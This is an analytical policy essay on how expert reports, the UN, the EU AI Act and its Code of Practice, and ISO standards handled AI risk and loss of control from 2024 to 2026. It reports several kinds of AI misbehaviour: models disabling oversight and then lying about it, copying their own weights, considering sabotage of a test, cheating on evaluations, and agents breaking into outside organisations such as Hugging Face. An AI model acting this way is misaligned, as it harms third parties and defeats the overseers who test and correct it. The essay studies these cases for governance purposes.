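NIST's own evaluators ran into a related problem when models cheated on tests, which weakens the results that an evidence rule depends on. In a later post, NIST warned that models may find new ways to cheat as they get better at solving problems. It advised evaluators to read the records of each test and close loopholes in the tasks.

These findings meet NIST's condition for adding a risk in a later revision, though they don't prove that NIST could have known in 2024 how quickly the evidence would build up. Murray and colleagues had also suggested that NIST state how far ahead the list looked, for example 12 or 24 months, instead of labelling future risks speculative. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 24 months after NIST published the profile.

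## Expert panels and international organizations report disagreement, 2024 to 2026

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared scientific account of advanced AI, but scientists disagreed about its worst risks. Other bodies handled such disagreement by limiting what they covered. The European Commission's experts confined general AI to a footnote in 2019, and NIST was about to leave "speculative risks" off its list for generative AI. Yoshua Bengio, who led the new review, reported the range of views instead.

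The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) came out in May 2024 with 75 contributors. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. All three cover general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks.

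### Who writes the report, and who can object

For the interim version, 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, and the OECD joined them for the first full edition. The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say. The British government supplies much of the secretariat and agreed to leave the content to the scientists. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, so a few of them can hold up a sentence. A government that dislikes one of Bengio's findings can complain but can't remove it, and no government has to endorse it.

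In 2024, panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could add their views at the back of the report, and only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did. Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. But Seoighe also wanted the report to say more about human rights assessments and regulation. Bengio wrote in the same document that discussing AI "in a balanced way" had been especially important.

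The two full editions have no such page and instead present disagreement in the main text, usually as what "some experts" believe, with references. Bengio kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, but later let Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and others review the full editions.

None of the editions recommends specific policies. Bengio left it to policymakers to balance opportunities against risks and to decide how cautious to be when a risk is ambiguous. This division is reasonable, because evidence can show how likely a harm is but not how much of it a society should tolerate. It probably also helped governments with very different policies to nominate people to the same panel. Recommendations are hard to avoid entirely, though. The interim report makes a mild one in its conclusion, where it says that the precautionary principle "implies an urgent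 need" to build consensus and spend money on understanding and addressing the risks.

The United States nominated an official from its Commerce Department for the first two versions. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 list of nominating countries includes the other 29 from the year before, but not the United States.

### How the account of loss of control changed

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
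|---|---|---|---|
| Expert views | Implausible; likely; or unlikely but severe enough to consider | Implausible; likely; or of "modest" likelihood but severe enough to consider | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |
| Systems at the time | No significant risk | No meaningful risk | Early signs of relevant abilities, but too weak for loss of control |
| Agents | "Very limited" abilities | Heavy investment, with rudimentary forms of some relevant abilities | Reliable on some half-hour programming tasks, but not on long ones |
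| Main evidence | Mathematical models and a few case studies | Tests of new models | Laboratory experiments in which models evaded oversight |

The evidence changed most. Bengio's 2024 interim report relied heavily on mathematical models of idealized agents, which suggested that many goal-directed systems would resist being switched off because a system that is off can't reach its goal. But most of this work assumed a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals. The report called the plausibility of the risk "highly contentious" and added that losing control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for years without bringing down the internet.

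By 2026 Bengio and colleagues could describe experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.) But models still could not reliably do other things needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing a cloud computing company's identity checks.

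Work on the report's 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before it was published OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the risk assessments were written. A year later, o3 was an example in the report's chapter on loss of control. Evaluators had given it a test of dangerous knowledge and told it that a high score could lead to "unlearning", the removal of that knowledge. The model's written reasoning included a guess that this might be a test of alignment and the question "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

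The description of expert opinion did not grow stronger along with the evidence. Between 2024 and 2025, the cautious middle group's view of the likelihood of loss of control rose from "low" to "modest". In 2026, the separate group that considered it likely disappeared from the summary of views. The phrase "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" still covers that group, but it also covers somebody who puts the chance at 1%. A minister who read only the latest edition would not learn that some experts expected loss of control to happen.

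None of the three descriptions gives numbers for the size of each group. Suppose nine out of ten experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 30%. The average is about 3%. If the proportions are reversed, the average is about 27%. "Expert opinion varies greatly" is true in both cases, yet most governments would want to respond to them differently. A poll would distinguish the two cases, though it would depend on who counted as an expert and would not settle who is right.

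Bengio and colleagues improved their explanation of why experts disagree about loss of control. In the 2025 edition, its likelihood depended mainly on whether AI systems would have the abilities needed to undermine control and whether they would use them. The 2026 edition added the deployment setting, including how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. Experts who disagree about extinction can still check these permissions, such as whether an agent may create accounts or start new servers.

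The 2026 edition also had a narrower scope than the 2025 edition. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues expected others, including the new UN panel, to cover the broader effects. The change made room for severe risks but exposed the report to the criticism that it neglected people whom AI was already harming, which critics had also made of the Bletchley summit. The 2026 chapter on loss of control covers systems that actively undermine their operators. It leaves out the slower loss of control that happens when people hand over decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors have done so.

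### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's best-known contribution to policy is the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve suddenly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may waste effort on an ineffective or unnecessary measure, but one that waits may be unprepared when harm occurs.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million, and there is a 20% chance that the danger it guards against is real. If the danger is real and nobody takes the precaution, the damage will be $200 million. A government can pay now, or wait and pay only if evidence of the danger appears. The expected cost of waiting depends on how likely that evidence is to arrive before the damage does:

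- If a real danger has a 90% chance of showing itself in time: 0.2 × (0.9 × $10 million + 0.1 × $200 million) = $5.8 million
- If it has a 50% chance: 0.2 × (0.5 × $10 million + 0.5 × $200 million) = $21 million

Waiting leads to a smaller loss than acting in the first case and more than twice the loss in the second. The break-even point is about 79%. The example assumes the precaution works and does no harm, which is often untrue of early regulation.

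Evidence may also be missing because models can often recognize tests, as Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026, five months before the UN panel did. This weakens the most popular way out of the dilemma, the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to add certain safeguards if tests find a certain ability. The promise is worth little if the model can hide that ability during tests. In 2025, Bengio mentioned a different approach, requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Missing evidence would then delay the release, whereas an if-then commitment lets it go ahead.

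The wording of the dilemma also changed. In 2025 Bengio wrote that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could "even make mitigation impossible". In the introduction to the 2026 edition, early measures might be "ineffective or even harmful", and waiting could leave societies "vulnerable to potential risks". The newer wording describes a more serious downside to acting early and is vaguer about the danger of waiting. Both statements are defensible, and the change may only be editorial, but the earlier version made it clearer that a government can repeal a bad rule but may be unable to undo a disaster.

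### The OECD's ten benefits and ten risks

The OECD was willing to name policies. In September 2023, its Expert Group on AI Futures discussed early results from a survey of possible benefits, risks and solutions. The group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it (OECD, 2024). Over its first year, it reviewed more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy actions (OECD, 2025).

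The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (November 2024) narrowed longer lists of benefits, risks and policies to ten each. The benefits include faster scientific progress and better forecasting. The risks include sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power and accidents in critical systems. The policies include clearer liability rules, investment in AI safety and "red lines" that AI should not cross.

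The lists have ten benefits and ten risks because of the format. The equal numbers don't show that the benefits and risks are of similar size, and a reader can't find the net effect by subtracting one list from the other.

The abstract also sounds milder than the paper. It names several risks but not misalignment, so an official who read only the abstract could easily have missed that the full list includes harm from inadequate methods of aligning AI with human preferences and values. The OECD listed misalignment as a separate risk four months after NIST declined to.

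The OECD's later work on the future of AI reached governments partly through Bengio's report. For the 2026 edition, the OECD supplied four scenarios for AI abilities in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today's. Scenarios are more useful to a planner than a list of opinions, because a ministry can ask what it would need in each one. Officials who disagree about which scenario will happen might still agree to buy a new testing laboratory, for example, if it would be useful in three of the four. Scenarios can also mislead readers who assume that all four are equally likely or that the truth lies somewhere in the middle.

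### The United Nations builds a panel and a dialogue

The UN's advisory body on AI, 39 experts appointed by the Secretary-General, published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The report focused less than the OECD on ranking risks and more on who gets to decide about them. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Its proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office within the UN.

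The body considered a stronger agency but did not recommend one yet. It thought governments might need one with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious, but did not say how serious they would have to be.

The General Assembly adopted the first two ideas in an August 2025 resolution, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as creating two new mechanisms. The panel publishes scientific assessments, and governments discuss them at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution limits the panel to two members of any one nationality or employer and asks for a yearly report that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The UN panel, co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa, is therefore required to follow the rule against recommending policies that Bengio had adopted by choice.

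The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). On 1 July 2026 they published their first report, which covers seven areas. China Daily (2026) gives its subtitle as "Evidence-based assessment of opportunities, risks and impacts of AI". According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the report warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

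Guterres drew a firmer conclusion than the panel was allowed to. He told governments at the launch, "Do not wait", and added, "We can no longer say we did not know", according to the United Nations. The other side of the evidence dilemma is that governments with a shared assessment can no longer claim ignorance, though they can still say that the experts disagree.

The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies, charities and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. The agenda covered safety, AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights. That breadth helps countries that worry more about lacking AI than about losing control of it, but two days is a short time for four such large subjects. Ressa told UN News that no country could deal with the technology alone, then asked of the UN, "will its Member States move?"

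The next session is in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University. Annual meetings are frequent by diplomatic standards, but at the rate the panel cited in July, the software tasks that agents can complete would become roughly three to six times as long in the ten months before that session.

### Keeping a risk in view, or putting off a decision

The strongest evidence that reporting a range of views keeps severe risks visible comes from the summer of 2026. In February, when experts still disagreed about whether loss of control was plausible, Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for it in a report. In September, Bengio used almost the same conditions to explain how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If they had required consensus for the report, as the European experts did in 2019, it would probably have had no chapter on loss of control, and officials would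 have had to work out the conditions after the incident.

However, the report did not predict the incident. In February it said, based on evidence published before December 2025, that the long autonomous operation needed for loss of control was "not yet feasible". In July that was still true of a permanent loss of control, but agents were doing much more without supervision. The report also said that the length of tasks agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would have doubled once between the deadline for evidence and the break-in, so readers had some warning that the report's description of agents would soon be out of date.

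Britain delayed regulating AI. In its manifesto for the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won, and in January 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, co-wrote a foreword to the first full edition of Bengio's report. The foreword noted that experts still disagreed about AI's trajectory and the scope of its impact, and promised to "maintain the momentum" of the effort towards scientific consensus, but did not mention the promised law. When the second edition came out 13 months later, ministers still had not introduced a bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote the new foreword, which promised more partnerships and research.

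Ministers wanted investment and had to consider how the United States would react to rules aimed at American companies. These concerns probably mattered more than scientific disagreement, but the disagreement gave ministers a respectable public reason for waiting. Waiting for consensus would be an odd policy for this risk, because experts disagree mostly about what future systems will do, and they may not agree until those systems exist.

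Including a range of views therefore suits a scientific report, but it is a poor way to decide when to act. The UN panel and Bengio's team could help governments decide, without recommending a policy, by asking each group of experts what finding would change their minds and publishing the answers. A government could then decide in advance how to respond to each finding. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that it was still difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before safeguards should become compulsory.

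## European law and consensus standards take different routes, 2021 to 2026

While British ministers waited for scientists to agree, the European Union passed the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the aim as a market in which "risks are adequately addressed and benefits are taken into account".

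Legislators assumed that the danger of most AI systems depends on how people use them, so they classified those systems by purpose. For a few very capable models, they assumed that the danger comes from the models' abilities, regardless of intended use. They addressed loss of control mainly in the rules for those models.

### Product rules based on intended use

The 2021 proposal resembled European safety law for machinery and medical devices. It would ban a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, including hiring, credit and policing. It would also cover AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates. Most other software would face few or no new duties.

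The sorting depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This definition works well for a program that ranks job applicants, because the seller knows what it is for and can test whether it treats men and women alike. The provider of a high-risk system must also deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse and ensure that a person can stop the system.

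During the negotiations, legislators replaced "human-defined objectives" in the definition of AI with "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD and NIST had likewise dropped "human-defined" from their definitions.

### Rules for systemic risk

The 2021 proposal was poorly suited to models without a particular purpose. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added definitions of "foundation model" and "large training runs" to its negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for such models and preferred codes of conduct. That December, negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for models with systemic risk.

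A systemic risk, in the legal definition, has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model is so widely used or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.
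- It can spread on a large scale through the products and companies that depend on the model.

"Reasonably foreseeable" requires less evidence than NIST did for its generative AI profile, because a harm can be foreseeable before it has happened. The definition does not mention loss of control, but the introductory recitals, which help courts interpret the law, repeat the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control and mention models that copy themselves.

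Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, what it covers changes over time. A model at the frontier this year could be well behind it in three years, with the same ability to break into computers. That ability might then no longer count as a risk specific to the frontier, though it would be just as dangerous to a hospital with old software.

Legislators also set a fixed number. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. A common estimate for language models is six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion fragments, would need:

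6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the heavier duties would presumably apply.

Computing power is easy to check and leaves little room for dispute, but it is a crude measure of danger. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and giving a model tools can make it far more useful as an agent. The European Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold, and it can consider the model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

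### What the Code of Practice requires

The law obliges providers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the law, but those that don't sign it have to show compliance another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out.

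The Code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks, including loss of control, for which NIST created no category. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the other three as cyber offense, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code includes misalignment, deception and evading oversight among the possible sources of loss of control.

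The main process has four steps, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces:

1. Identify the systemic risks that could come from the model.
2. Analyze each one, for example by testing whether the model can evade oversight.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and assess the model again.

The company has to define risk tiers in advance and say what safeguards each would require. For loss of control, one tier might be a model that can copy itself to an outside server without help. The company then estimates when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing models. This forces it to think about an ability before a model has it, and gives the regulator a forecast to compare with later results.

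The drafters also asked signatories to take account of the precautionary principle when the science is too poor for a complete assessment, and to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when looking for risks. NIST, by contrast, had used future systems as its example of what to leave out.

A company must complete the full process at least before it puts a model on the market, and again after certain changes. Earlier, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also treats a large training run as a major decision that calls for a structured risk assessment. Signatories have to report incidents within set limits, which the law firm BCLP gives as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

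The weakest point is the word "acceptable". Each company writes its own criteria for it and has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This is stricter than NIST's approach, since a regulator sees the reasoning and can challenge it. But two companies with equally dangerous models could set different limits and both consider themselves compliant until the regulator objects.

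In August 2025, the European Commission (2025) listed the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the law still applies to it.

Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the 60-member Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office. Because of his involvement, these documents' agreement about loss of control is weaker evidence than it would be if people who had never worked together had written them.

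### Does the Act cover agents?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", although agents are not a separate legal category. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply. The document describes these views as preliminary.

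*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that the duties depend on an agent's purpose, functions and field of use, and on who provides and deploys it. An agent that can spend a customer's money, for example, doesn't face stricter rules simply because it is an agent.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a fixed "intended purpose" doesn't suit a system that works out new ways of reaching its goal while it runs. It also argues that the legal division between a system's provider and the company that uses it breaks down when several components act together. Both criticisms apply more to the product rules than to the rules on systemic risk, which don't require anyone to predict a model's use.

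The Commission has tried to narrow the gap with draft guidelines. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that under these guidelines a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including contracts and terms of service. This is a sensible default, but excluding a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, in the terms of service does not stop an agent from doing it.

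Under another part of the draft, AI systems linked in one task would count together as a high-risk system. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests agents over several turns, argues that the provider of a general-purpose agent would therefore have to meet the duties for high-risk systems if an employee used the agent to filter applications. If the Commission keeps this interpretation, providers will have a strong reason to restrict what their agents can do as well as the uses their terms allow.

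### Models that never leave the laboratory

The summer's break-ins raised the harder question of whether the law covers models that have not been released. The legal definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes an equally broad exemption for research, testing and development before release. As described there, the exemption would seem to apply to the internal research model that had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face intrusion.

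The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. The law gives this reading some support, because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that an exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies not to assume that the law exempts models they keep in-house.

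Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around events such as placing something on the market.

The Commission's reading is easiest to defend for a model that the company plans to release to customers, because the company will eventually have to account for the model's whole development. It is harder to apply to an experimental model that the company never sells. The legal term "putting into service" could cover internal use, but its definition refers to a company's own use "in the Union", so a developer that runs its experiments only in California could argue that it hasn't put the model into service. A court or legislators need to settle the question clearly, because a model may be able to reach outside computers whether or not anyone has bought it.

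### Enforcement begins while other duties wait

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that providers must address.

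According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, telling AI companies on 11 September to "get their house in order" and saying the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company could respond by saying it had shut the model down and now used another. A recall would also do little about a model that was never on sale.

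Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounted that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The tech commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

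By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would test the disputed exemption.

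An earlier case suggests that companies may not report incidents even when rules require it. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

The product rules have moved in the opposite direction. Legislators postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission attributed the proposed changes to implementation problems that companies and others had raised in 2025, including delays to the technical standards. The Commission had first suggested linking the start of the duties to the standards' readiness, but legislators chose fixed dates.

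As a result, the EU can already question a developer about the risk of losing control of a model, while a person rejected by biased hiring software has to wait until the end of 2027 for the Act's main protections. Critics of the Bletchley summit had feared this order of priorities. In the EU, it arose mostly because hiring software falls under rules that needed standards, while the rules for general-purpose models could start with a Code.

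### How consensus standards define risk

ISO and IEC published *ISO/IEC 23894*, their guidance on managing AI risk, in February 2023. That December they published *ISO/IEC 42001*, which sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. Outside auditors can certify a company against *ISO/IEC 42001* but not *ISO/IEC 23894*, which contains only guidance.

Both use ISO's general definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Suppose a delivery company wants to cut its costs by 10% and gives an AI agent control of its routes. The agent might save 15% or send every van to the wrong town. ISO's definition covers both outcomes, because an effect can be good or bad. A manager who uses it therefore considers opportunities and dangers together from the start. The law defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which leaves out the opportunities.

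If the same agent broke into a competitor's computer to find faster routes, the company might still meet its cost target, so the break-in might not count as a risk. *ISO/IEC 23894* partly deals with this by suggesting objectives that include safety, fairness and privacy. *ISO/IEC 42001* goes further and requires an assessment of the consequences for individuals and society. Management still decides how much risk to accept.

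The Commission's research center judged in 2024 that international risk standards centered on organizations did not meet the needs of a law meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are therefore writing a separate risk management standard for the AI Act.

A certificate also covers less than a customer might expect. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under *ISO/IEC 42001*, about a year and a half before its model got into other organizations' systems. Auditors check how a company manages AI and do not guarantee how each experimental model will behave, so the incident doesn't show that they made a mistake.

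### What ISO means by consensus

ISO defines consensus as general agreement, with no "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group concerned. Delegates must try to reconcile conflicting arguments, but they don't all have to agree. National members then vote on a draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count.

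If the only votes come from 40 participating countries, 11 against are enough to stop a draft that the other 29 support. In practice, a committee tries to resolve objections long before the vote. Often the easiest way is to delete a disputed passage or make it more general, as the European Commission's ethics experts did with general AI in 2019.

Consensus works very well for paper sizes and screw threads. A standard is useful only if many companies adopt it, and they are more likely to adopt something their own experts helped to write. Consensus also protects companies from requirements that no one knows how to test. But on loss of control, a committee that fairly represents the range of expert opinion will probably agree on something weaker than many of its members believe. *ISO/IEC 23894* lists the level of automation as a source of risk but has no separate entry for misalignment.

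Standards are also slow to write and revise. ISO projects commonly have schedules of up to three years. Members review a published standard at least every five years, and a revision can then take years more. *ISO/IEC 23894* appeared three months after ChatGPT, so its drafters had done most of their work before companies started deploying general-purpose chatbots on a large scale. A committee can start a revision early, but someone has to propose it and enough countries have to provide experts.

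ISO can move more quickly by publishing a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when members can't yet agree on a full standard. In 2024 ISO and IEC used this route for a document on the controllability of automated AI systems, which covers how people take back control from a machine. The EU still has no legal definition of an "AI agent", but ISO and IEC defined one in 2022 as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals.

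European standards writers are now working on agents too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, that covers the risks of letting an agent use tools. One issue is where to enforce limits on what an agent may do. Telling the model not to open a file works only if the model obeys, while separate software can block access whatever the model attempts. A standards committee can work on this issue without agreeing about extinction or even about misalignment, which may be why it can make progress.

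In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the cybersecurity standard was still a draft in April 2026. The standards are formally voluntary, but a company that follows one accepted by the Commission is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

This could eventually affect the Code of Practice too, because providers may rely on it only until a harmonized European standard replaces it. If a committee had to write that standard by consensus, members who considered loss of control too speculative would have another chance to remove the risk or reduce it to a general sentence about human oversight.

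### Comparing the routes

| Question | AI Act: product rules | AI Act: systemic risk and the Code | ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How is risk defined? | Probability of harm combined with its severity | The same, for large-scale harm specific to frontier capabilities | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad |
| What is in scope? | Systems with listed uses or safety functions | The most capable general-purpose models; coverage of internal research is disputed | Any organization that chooses to take part |
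| How much evidence is needed? | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Reasonably foreseeable harm, with extrapolation from trends | The organization decides, within the process it has adopted |
| Who sets the tolerance? | Legislators ban some uses; providers judge the remaining risk under supervision | The company proposes limits and the AI Office can challenge them | The organization's management |
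| Is loss of control listed? | No, though human oversight is required | Yes | No separate category for misalignment |

The rules on systemic risk address loss of control most directly, largely because the Code includes it in a list that signatories can't skip, but they apply to the fewest companies. A small firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model may have no direct duties under them, even if it gives the agent access to a payment system. The product rules and ISO standards could apply to that firm, but they wouldn't necessarily lead it to consider whether the agent might pursue the wrong goal.

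### Objections from companies and campaigners

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. That same month, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause on some of the Act's main duties. They got a 16-month delay for most high-risk systems. Their complaint about missing standards was fair, since a company can't easily build to an unfinished specification. The complaint was less persuasive for systemic risk, where the companies already had a detailed Code.

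The chairs of the Code's safety chapter shared one of industry's concerns, that the computing threshold could cover too many models. They had written the chapter for an estimated 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Applying the heaviest duties to all of them would burden companies whose models posed no unusual danger and use up the regulator's time.

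Civil society groups were often unhappy for different reasons. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting of the Code in 2025 because it thought the text neglected threats to reliable information. Signatories have to consider risks to fundamental rights, but these don't have the same compulsory status as the four named risks. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI standards. Unlike large firms, a charity for people wrongly denied benefits usually can't pay staff to attend years of meetings.

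Others worry more about enforcement than about the text. The Code's chairs wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the law, told Soares that the office had the legal powers it needed but not enough political backing, money or expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that information requests alone would not enforce the law.

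Pandit wanted regulators to say which safeguards they could demand after an incident. He suggested cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixed the safety problems. If regulators can apply this measure to models under test, it would do more to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face than recalling a product from customers would.

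## Governments turn from safety to opportunity and security, 2025 to early 2026

In February 2025, heads of government and technology executives met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Experts were still drafting Europe's Code of Practice, and President Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier.

### Vance in Paris

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said conferences on new technology were often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that AI called for the opposite. The Washington Times (2025) reported his best-known line, that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

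Vance argued that restricting AI now would protect established companies from newer ones and paralyze a technology with uses in medicine, national security and much else. He conceded that not all concerns about safety "go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

Vance's examples of bad regulation were European rules on online content and personal data. He said that smaller firms faced endless compliance costs under the data rules and that some blocked European users instead. That is a fair complaint about badly designed rules, but neither law is about testing AI models for dangerous abilities. He also promised that AI "will never replace human beings". This is a prediction about all future AI, and it is at least as hard to support as many predictions of doom.

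Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the summit's joint statement. The United States and Britain refused, as ThePrint noted. The statement says little about AI's dangers. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories give priority to wider access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only place where the word "risks" appears. At Bletchley, governments had acknowledged possible catastrophic harm and problems of control.

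Britain's stated objection was nearly the opposite of Vance's. A government spokesperson said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

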